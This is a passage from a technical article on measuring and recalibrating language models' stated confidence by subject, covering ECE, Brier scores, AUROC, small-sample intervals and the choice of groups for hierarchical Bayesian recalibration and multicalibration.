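# Calibrating language model confidence by subject: hierarchical Bayesian recalibration and multicalibration

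## What a model's stated confidence means and what calibration promises

A large language model's stated confidence is the probability it reports, in words or numbers, that its answer is correct. For example, when asked what year a treaty took effect, it may give a year and add that it is 90% sure. A reader can take such figures literally if the model is calibrated, which means that a share p of the answers it gives with stated confidence p are correct, so nine in ten of its answers at 90% are right.

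Models produce answers faster than people can check them, so someone has to decide whether to accept each answer, send it to a person or withhold it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that confidence scores could guide these decisions. Their usefulness depends on how well they match accuracy, which varies between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Sánchez gave several current models the same 102-item chart-reading quiz. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.9 and 97.8 out of 100, but GPT-5.6-sol was right on 97.1% of the items and Gemini on 84.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right on 97.1% but stated an average confidence of only 89.3. A single model can also be equally confident in two subjects but less accurate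 in one of them, and an overall average hides this difference.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of getting a model to write a probability in its reply. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a two-step version, in which the model is shown its own full response and rates it from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Either way, the method needs only text, so it works with any model behind a commercial interface.

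Models mostly use a few values on the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on three sets of benchmark questions and found that the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42% of its answers and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. A long run of answers that all carry the same number is therefore close to what these models produce.

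A model's stated confidence may come from a real evaluation of its answer and still leave out much of what its activations contain. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B and observed how its stated confidence changed. They found that the information behind the number was already present at the token just after the answer, and that it accounted for variation in confidence that token probabilities did not. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry a good internal signal of their accuracy, but that the direction encoding stated confidence lies almost at right angles to it (cosine similarity below 0.04). It is therefore safer to treat stated confidence as a raw measurement, to be corrected against answers that people have marked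 right or wrong, than as a probability.

A second source is the probability the model gives to its own words. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns each a probability. The usual score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

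This score depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four datasets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The choice of context also reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. This calls into question an earlier finding by Tian and colleagues that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often with half the calibration error. Kumaran and colleagues also note that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities.

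Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a hybrid called P(True). The model generates an answer, then is shown the question with that answer and asked whether the answer is true. The score is the probability it assigns to the reply "True". Showing the model several of its other attempts beforehand improved the judgement.

The last common method is agreement, which means asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and taking the share of replies that match the most frequent answer. Six matching replies out of eight give a confidence of 0.75. Each repetition adds computation, and the method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. In Meyer and colleagues' test on 99 trivia questions, three further attempts all repeated the original mistake for four of the nine errors by DeepSeek Flash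 and two of the eight by Claude Sonnet 5. Those counts are tiny, but the problem is general because asking again changes the wording more readily than it changes a misconception. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 very hard science questions and found that none was dependable on its own, with only weak rank correlations with correctness (0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, respectively).

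*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists two further families of methods. One trains a separate model to predict whether an answer is correct, and the other trains a small classifier on the original model's internal states to do the same. All of these methods produce a confidence score, which is any number between 0 and 1 that someone uses as the probability that an answer is correct. The definitions below apply to any confidence score, however it was produced.

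### Calibration, squared error and sorting

Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let f be the score. The score is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f = p) = p for every value p that it takes. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the standard summary of how far a model falls short of this. To compute it, we sort answers into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

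A recent experiment gives figures to work with. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability of success for each. It then attacked them. These are forecasts made before the work, not confidence in a finished answer, but the arithmetic is the same. For the 87 conjectures that survived an audit:

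| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513

The model expected to solve about 54 of the conjectures and solved nine.

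The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It needs no bins, and lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for an incorrect one. Ten answers at 0.9 with nine correct therefore have a Brier score of (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. With only eight correct, the Brier score is 0.17. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) splits the Brier score into the squared calibration error and the variance in outcomes that the confidence leaves unexplained. With eight correct, these are (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Because of the second part, a model can have a lower Brier score than another and still be less well calibrated. Khaitan and colleagues' model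 had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have had with a confidence of 0.5 on every answer.

Neither number directly measures discrimination, which is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.7 and two incorrect ones score 0.8 and 0.4. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

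Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration, or vice versa. The conjecture forecasts were very poor as probabilities, yet their AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with the highest scores and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with time for only a few would have done well to follow the ranking. The opposite failure is easier to miss. Xia and colleagues simulated a method that ignores both question and answer and always outputs the average accuracy, 0.5. With an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50, it was perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing what to check. *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together for this reason. Accuracy is no substitute for any of them. When *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) compared 15 frontier models by Brier score, the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

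Recalibration uses labelled answers to adjust a model's scores without changing the model, and it can improve calibration more easily than discrimination. Applying a single rising curve to every score preserves their order, and AUROC depends only on that order. How well the order separates right answers from wrong ones varies by subject. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across three open reasoning models, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.79 on mathematics questions and 0.57 on law. A correction can make the average score on law match the accuracy, but it cannot by itself show which law answers are wrong. Adding information sometimes helps. Averaging stated confidence with agreement over two attempts raised the law figure to 0.65, though Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from a similar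 average on their trivia questions.

### Three subjects at 0.9

Take a model that answers 820 questions in three subjects and states a confidence of 0.9 every time. People then mark all the answers.

| Subject | Correct | Share correct | Stated minus actual | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 380 of 400 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.050 |
| Mathematics | 340 of 400 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.130 |
| Maritime law | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.330 |
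| All three | 732 of 820 | 0.893 | +0.007 | 0.096 |

History and mathematics together have 720 correct answers out of 800, or 90%. The model is underconfident in one subject and overconfident in the other, so the two errors cancel and the ECE for the pair is zero. Calibration is far worse in maritime law than in either, but that subject has only 20 of the 820 answers, so it raises the overall error only to 0.007. The bottom row alone would therefore make the model appear very well calibrated.

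Real models show the same masking. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found that LLaMA-65B, now an old model, had a lower calibration error on 57 exam subjects combined than on most of the subjects individually. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual model with an ECE of 0.045 across its Portuguese test items but 0.312 on those about dates and times. ECE tends to be inflated in small groups, which explains some of the gap but is unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference. A mixture of easy and hard subjects is enough to produce this pattern, since models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

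In the same example, replacing the flat 0.9 with each subject's own share correct (0.95, 0.85 and 0.60) lowers the Brier score modestly, from 0.096 to 0.091. AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.66 because answers that had all been tied now fall into three ranks, though answers within each subject remain tied. A separate correction for each subject can reorder answers across subjects, which a single curve for all subjects cannot do.

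### From the average to the single question

The strength of a calibration guarantee depends on the set of answers over which it has to hold. Marginal calibration, the weakest guarantee, holds on average over all questions, so it serves a user whose questions come in the same mix as the labelled ones. It can mislead a shipping lawyer who asks only about maritime law, because a marginally calibrated model can still be right on only 60% of the maritime law questions it answers with 0.9 confidence.

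Calibration within separate subjects would fix her problem but can still leave others. Suppose 100 of the 400 history questions ask for an exact date, and the model gets 80 of those right and all the other 300 right. A corrected score of 0.95 is then accurate for history overall but much too high for the date questions. Some maritime law questions also ask for dates, so the group of date questions overlaps both subjects. Correcting the scores for dates will shift the averages for history and law, and correcting those may shift the average for dates again. Calibration within overlapping groups requires the scores to be accurate for every group at once, where a group is a set of question and answer pairs defined by a property that can be checked when the answer is given. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced this stronger requirement, under the name multicalibration, in *Calibration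 for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, for predictions about people such as loan applicants.

A reviewer would like a guarantee about the one answer on the screen. Detommaso and colleagues point out that the idea of a probability for a single answer is already shaky, since the answer is either right or wrong and its "probability" may simply be 1 or 0. A more serious problem is that data cannot determine this probability. In the example of the 800 history and mathematics answers, the model might have a 0.9 chance of being right on each question, or it might be bound to be right on nine-tenths of the questions and wrong on the rest, with nothing visible to distinguish them. If no question is ever repeated, both possibilities produce the same kind of record, however many answers are collected.

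Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Suppose a procedure gives, for each new question, an interval that contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever distribution the data come from. This guarantee is called distribution-free because it assumes only that labelled and later answers come from the same source. Barber proved that, where no single question has a positive chance of recurring, such an interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time, so it has to be wide. If the true probability is 0.9 for every question, her formula gives an average width of at least 0.75, however many labelled answers are available.

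Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, reached a matching result for numerical outcomes. A deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on average and within groups chosen in advance, but it cannot guarantee calibration for each individual case or for every sufficiently large group chosen afterwards. No test on finite data can confirm that it has achieved these stronger forms of calibration. Partly random forecasts can achieve them, but averaging out the randomness removes this property, and reviewers have little use for a score that changes each time they check it.

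There are still two ways to get narrow intervals. The first relies on questions repeating. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that intervals can be narrow when the number of distinct inputs is small compared with the square of the number of labelled answers. For 820 labels that square is about 670,000, so a help desk that answers the same few thousand questions is far better placed to get narrow intervals than a service open to any request. The second is to add an assumption, such as that similar questions have similar chances of a correct answer. The assumption may be reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on it being true.

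### What the score has to decide

The choice between accepting, reviewing and withholding an answer usually depends on a review threshold, the score below which an answer goes to a person. With the raw scores in the example, no threshold helps. At 0.85 all 820 answers pass, including 88 errors, and at 0.95 all 820 go to review. The subject scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 make more selective review possible. A threshold of 0.8 sends only the 20 maritime-law answers to review, where careful checking finds eight errors. A threshold of 0.9 adds the mathematics answers, so reviewers check 420 answers and find 68 of the 88 errors. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed error does relative to the effort of checking an answer. If no maritime lawyer is available, it may be sensible to withhold the maritime-law answers and lose the 12 good ones.

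Small changes in a confidence score also matter when a decision depends on a threshold. Meyer and colleagues asked two models to rate the same answers again under reworded but equivalent requests. The scores moved by only 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. A correction learned under one wording may not hold under another.

The harder problem is that the 0.60 rests on only 20 labelled answers, with a 95% interval from about 0.39 to 0.78. The stated 0.9 is clearly too high for maritime law, but 20 labels are too few to tell whether the right score is 0.45 or 0.75, and most organisations will have many subjects with this little data. Hierarchical Bayesian recalibration fits a calibration curve for each group and assumes that the curves come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the same data. The curve for maritime law therefore also uses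 information from the other 800 answers. Multicalibration adjusts the scores until they are approximately calibrated within every group of a chosen collection at once, including overlapping groups, and does not assume that the groups are similar.

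## Measuring whether confidence is reliable in each subject

The 0.60 for maritime law came from 20 labelled answers, and most organisations start with none. Checking a model's confidence in a subject means asking it questions from that subject, marking its answers and comparing the share correct with its confidence scores. Splitting a sample by subject leaves few answers in each part and even fewer errors, so chance alone can make two subjects look very different.

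### From questions to a table

The first step is to hold constant everything that could change the confidence score: the model version, the prompt wording, the sampling settings and the rule for extracting the score from the reply. Even then, scores vary somewhat between runs. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave GLM-5 the same 598 multiple-choice questions twice, three months apart, with the same prompt and settings. On 98.5% of the questions, the model was either right both times or wrong both times, but its confidence scores in the two runs correlated at only 0.71.

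The next step is to draw the questions, ideally at random from those that users ask. Taking a set number from each subject helps, because a simple random sample contains very few questions from rare subjects. Any overall figure then has to weight each subject by its share of real use. People mark the answers, preferably without seeing the model's confidence, which might sway them in close cases.

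Some replies contain no usable confidence number, and mishandling them can produce a false result. The Atlas collects answers and stated confidence from 33 models. In the first version of the Atlas, the program that read the replies filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it found none, including for 980 of the 1,500 replies from OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B. Cacioli treated these values as genuine and reported that the model's confidence varied wildly, with an AUROC of 0.530, close to chance. Version 2 withdrew that result. The AUROC was 0.800 on the 518 replies that remained after exclusions.

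Dropping answers that have no confidence score can also mislead, because they do not occur at random. GPT-oss-120B gave no confidence score on 59% of the natural science questions and 74% of the factual ones. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept refusals in and scored each as a random guess with 25% confidence, since excluding them would make a model that refuses the hard questions look better than it is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) instead reports the share of readable replies separately and leaves out any test where it falls below 80%. One rewording of the questions lowered Microsoft's Phi-4-mini below that cutoff, to 75.6%. For someone deciding which answers to check, the simplest rule is to send every answer without a score to a person and count how often this happens in each subject.

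The last step is to make a table for each subject. Each row covers one stated confidence value and shows the number of answers, the share that were correct, and the difference between that share and the stated value. Models mostly write the same few values, so this often works without grouping them into bins.

### What 20 answers can show

Each share correct needs an interval. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors. If a share p̂ of n answers is correct and z = 1.96, its ends are

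(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 correct out of 20, the Wilson interval is 0.584 ± 0.197, or about 0.39 to 0.78. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when p̂ is near 0 or 1. For 20 correct out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model can never be wrong, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1.

These are the intervals for the three subjects in which the model always states 0.9:

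| Subject | Correct | Share correct | 95% interval | Stated minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 380 of 400 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.97 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| Mathematics | 340 of 400 | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.88 | +0.02 to +0.09 |
| Maritime law | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.78 | +0.12 to +0.51 |

None of the intervals contains 0.9, so the direction of the error is fairly clear in all three subjects, but its size is well measured only in the first two. In maritime law, the direction is clear only because the error is so large. If the model had got 16 of the 20 answers right, the interval would have run from 0.58 to 0.92, and the sample could not have shown overconfidence. Measuring an accuracy near 0.6 to within 0.05 either way takes about 370 answers.

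### Why small subjects look badly calibrated

ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so chance errors accumulate instead of cancelling. As *V-ECE* (2026) points out, this makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model spreads its answers evenly over scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Its measured ECE would average about 0.04 with 400 answers and about 0.175 with 20. A ranking by ECE will therefore tend to place the subjects with the fewest answers as the worst calibrated.

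Using fewer bins reduces this bias. With all 20 answers in one bin, the average falls to about 0.08. But wide bins can hide real errors, because opposite errors within a bin cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. A bin from 0.8 to 0.9 might hold ten answers at 0.82, all correct, and ten at 0.88, seven of them correct. The average score and the share correct are both 0.85, so the bin shows no gap, yet each score is wrong by 0.18. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) stresses that the result depends heavily on the number of bins, and notes that no estimator can reliably recover squared ECE from a finite sample without some assumption about the data.

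*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes corrected versions of ECE. One simulates the chance variation in each bin and subtracts the amount this adds to the total. The result can be slightly negative, but the review recommends corrected versions for testing calibration because tests based on plain ECE reject well-calibrated models too often. For a subject with 20 answers, the average score minus the share correct is more useful. It has no upward bias and shows the direction of the error, though opposite errors at different scores can still cancel out.

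The Brier score also avoids the bias, but it is a poor way to compare subjects because it depends on how hard each subject is. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.24 in a subject where it is right 60% of the time and 0.05 in one where it is right 95% of the time.

### Many subjects and related questions

Checking calibration in many subjects will produce false alarms. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, covers 57 subjects. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated in all of them, checking each with a 95% interval would wrongly flag about three as miscalibrated on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%.

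The subject that looks worst is especially likely to look that way partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 85% in each of 20 subjects, and each subject has 20 labelled answers, there is a 75% chance that at least one subject will score 70% or lower. Partial pooling counters this by pulling extreme results from subjects with few labelled answers towards the overall pattern.

The usual safeguard is to require stronger evidence when making more comparisons. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 15 comparisons, it tests the smallest against 0.05/15, the next against 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Atlas compares six groups of subjects in pairs, for 15 comparisons in total. The difference between factual recall and natural science had a p-value of 0.005, which would look convincing alone, but Holm's correction raised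 it to 0.057, above the 0.05 threshold.

All of these calculations assume that answers are independent, but a model tends to get questions about the same document or rule right or wrong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found that questions cluster by meaning even within single MMLU subjects, much more strongly in world history than in college biology. On four sets of attack prompts given to two small models, they estimated that the total number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent ones.

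This could matter a lot for maritime law. Suppose the 20 questions come from four shipping contracts, five from each, and outcomes within a contract have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, which leaves the equivalent of fewer than seven independent answers. The interval widens to about 0.26 to 0.86, nearly reaching the stated 0.9, so even the evidence of overconfidence becomes weak.

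Repeating the same questions measures the model's randomness, but only new questions reduce the uncertainty about a subject. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each of their 200 questions three times and reported the variation between runs. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.5% in every run, so the standard deviation was zero. The margin of error for its accuracy on 200 different questions is still about six percentage points either way.

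### How much the prompt matters

Small changes in the wording of a prompt's instruction seem to matter little. Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", without changing the question itself. When the answer's meaning stayed the same, the standard deviation of stated confidence averaged 0.01 on science questions and 0.02 on questions about people, places and other entities, across 11 models that are now old. *I-CALM* (2026) tried five wordings with GPT-4o mini in each subject of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Within each subject, the intervals for ECE and Brier score overlapped across the wordings. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of no effect, but they suggest that wording mattered less than the difference between the worst subjects, law and engineering, and the others.

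Meyer and colleagues found larger changes when they reworded the request for the confidence itself. The earlier result is compatible with this, since it came from changing how the prompt asks for an answer. A change of format can have a much bigger effect. For 20 of the models in the Atlas, Cacioli also had results from a test in which the model decides whether to keep or withdraw each answer. How well these decisions separated right answers from wrong ones did not correlate with how well the models' 0-to-100 confidence did so on MMLU (rank correlation 0.00). The two tests also used different questions, so the format may not be the only reason. Still, a measurement made with one kind of confidence request should not be used in place of one made with another.

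### Discrimination in 33 models

The Atlas is the broadest comparison of subjects. Cacioli selected 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects, and tested models on them in March and April 2026. Each model gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no instruction to reason first. The study measures discrimination, not calibration.

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
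|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly stable. Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, and the applied group, which includes law, medicine and accounting, came first every time. Formal reasoning was in the bottom two in 93% of the resamples and natural science in 92%. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, the applied group was reliably ahead of every other group except factual recall, and no other pair differed reliably. The models were least accurate on the applied questions, at 82.8% on average, so low accuracy is not a simple explanation for the pattern.

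The results for single models are much weaker. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so estimates are imprecise when a model makes few errors. The 198 combinations of model and subject group had a median of 20 errors each, and 28 had fewer than ten. The median 95% interval for AUROC was 0.20 wide, twice the gap between the best and worst groups. Precise estimates get harder to obtain as models improve, because a model that is right 95% of the time has to answer 2,000 questions to produce 100 errors.

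To test whether each model had a stable pattern of strong and weak subjects, Cacioli split the questions into random halves and computed the six AUROCs in each. The median correlation between halves was about 0.16, so the pattern in one half barely predicts the pattern in the other. The models' overall AUROCs, however, correlated at 0.87 between halves. The Atlas is therefore a reasonable guide to which models discriminate better on MMLU, but a poor guide to any one model's weak subjects.

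Gemini 2.5 Pro has the widest gap between subjects of the 33 models, with an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, about chance, on natural science. Cacioli argues that this is not sampling noise, because the intervals for the two scores are far apart. But the science interval, 0.470 to 0.497, is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling only seven errors and so can't reflect errors unlike those seven. If the model had made one more error and given it the lowest confidence of all, the AUROC would have risen to about 0.55. The gap may well be real, but chance has probably exaggerated it, since it is the largest of 33.

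Subjects in the same group were no more alike in their AUROC across models than subjects in different groups, with an average correlation of 0.173 in both cases. A good result for applied subjects in general is therefore weak evidence of a good result in law, and even weaker evidence for a narrower subject such as maritime law.

### Calibration and difficulty

Differences in calibration are larger, and much of the pattern follows difficulty. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. For five of the sets, the averages across the models were:

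| Question set | Questions | Correct | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others. The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model as well as the subject. Four models solved 95% to 97% of them, while the other seven solved 29% to 45%. GPT-4o was badly overconfident on these puzzles, with an average confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 36%. OpenAI's o3 was clearly underconfident, with an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 97%. The sample is small, at 86 of 230 questions, because the researchers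 kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To isolate difficulty, the researchers built a sixth set, LifeEval, which asks a model to guess the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age. The model then states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, so the difficulty varies while the topic stays the same. Official US life tables supply the real probability. Average confidence was too high for the one-year range (34.2%, against a real probability of 9.6%) and too low for the 20-year range (80.5%, against 92.0%).

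This is probably because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In the extreme case, the model that always states 0.9, confidence does not change at all. The five reasoning models in the study followed difficulty much more closely, with confidence that correlated with the real probability at 0.94 on average, against 0.48 for the other six. Some of the reasoning models had apparently memorised the life tables, but the overall pattern remained without the answers that showed signs of this.

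The categories in ConfidenceBench correspond more to kinds of failure than to academic subjects. It has 50 private questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise mathematics, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Nearly all of the 15 models had high accuracy on mathematics, and their confidence matched it well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the exception, and its severe overconfidence on spatial and word questions contributed to its Brier score of 0.367. This is worse than the 0.1875 a model would score by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

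On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25%, the chance of guessing one option in four, but were right more often than that. The researchers count this as underconfidence. The answer options may instead have made some answers guessable, in which case the result reflects how the questions were written more than what the models knew. Modest differences between categories are uncertain because each category has only 50 questions. If a model's true accuracy is near 50%, its measured accuracy has a margin of about 14 points either way.

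### Which differences hold up

The best-supported finding is that stated confidence tends to be too high on tasks that are hard for a model and too low on those that are very easy for it. This pattern appears across many models, and LifeEval reproduces it with the topic held fixed. Because the pattern concerns difficulty, the high calibration error for law and engineering in *I-CALM* could reflect harder questions rather than a problem specific to those subjects.

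But difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the differences in calibration between subjects. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, built samples in which 35% to 65% of answers were correct, which limits how much accuracy can differ between subjects. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.19 on factual questions, 0.29 on logic and 0.32 on mathematics. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.08, 0.27 and 0.11. Differences in accuracy within that range could still produce part of these gaps, but the two models clearly differ on mathematics.

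A change of language can also reverse the usual pattern of overconfidence where accuracy is lower. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same MMLU questions in 15 languages, using token probabilities as the confidence score. Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in the other languages, where it was less accurate but underconfident. For the newer Qwen3, the figures were much closer, at 0.121 and 0.137.

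Measured confidence also depends on how many correct answers a question has. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares questions that have one correct answer with questions that have six. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 48% of the single-answer questions and 62% of the six-answer questions, but agreement between its repeated answers fell from 51% to 36% because it gave different correct answers. Its stated confidence fell only from 95% to 92%. A model's confidence could therefore seem unreliable in a subject because many of the questions, such as "name a river in France", have several correct answers.

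On MMLU with the Atlas's prompt, there is good evidence that discrimination is better in applied subjects than in formal ones, but other tests found the opposite. Del and colleagues found much better discrimination in mathematics than in law, and in Kale's tests mathematics had the highest AUROC for both GPT-5.4 (0.75) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.79). Working through a problem may help a model detect its mistakes, which could explain the difference. When Kale asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence before it solved the mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The Atlas did not ask models to reason first. But DeepSeek-R1 reasons by default, and its discrimination was still worse on the Atlas's formal questions than on the applied ones (0.745 against 0.843), though it made only 13 errors on the formal questions. The evidence does not yet support a general claim that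 models detect their own mistakes better in law than in mathematics, or the reverse.

The newest models in these comparisons date from spring 2026. One half of a model's own results predicted the other half poorly, so someone using a later model for maritime law has little choice but to label that model's answers to maritime law questions.

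## Choosing the groups and collecting labelled answers

Someone has to decide which questions count as maritime law before people can label a model's answers to them. This choice of groups limits what recalibration can achieve, because the hierarchical Bayesian method and multicalibration both correct errors only in the groups they are given. For example, if the list includes history but not date questions, either method can leave confidence scores much too high on date questions while showing no remaining error on the listed groups.

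Detommaso and colleagues point out that almost any feature of the question or the user can define a group, but the system must be able to check that feature when it serves the answer. A group can therefore be "questions that mention a contract" but not "answers that a client later disputed", since the dispute comes after the answer is served. The same rule has to sort both the labelled questions and the live ones. If an expert sorts the labelled questions by hand and a program sorts the live ones, the corrections will be applied to a somewhat different set of questions from the one used to estimate them.

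### Ways to form groups

Existing subject labels are the easiest groups to explain. MMLU comes with them, and a company may already route questions by department. Subject labels also tend to match how people divide responsibility, since a shipping lawyer is responsible for maritime law regardless of which other questions an algorithm groups with it. But people rarely label their questions by subject, so a classifier usually has to do it.

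The classifier's mistakes do most harm in small groups, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its safety for a rare subject. Suppose it sorts 99% of the 820 questions correctly but files eight maritime law questions under history, and those are the eight that the model got wrong. The history group now has 380 correct answers out of 408, so its calibrated score is 0.93. The 12 answers left in maritime law are all correct and score 1. Both groups look perfectly calibrated, yet the 20 real maritime law answers have an average score of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.60. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) proves a limit on this damage. When each error is multiplied by the group's share of all answers, the error in the true group exceeds the error in the classifier's version by at most the share of all answers that the classifier misplaces. Here that share is 8 out of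 820, or about 0.01, which allows an error of 0.40 within a group of 20.

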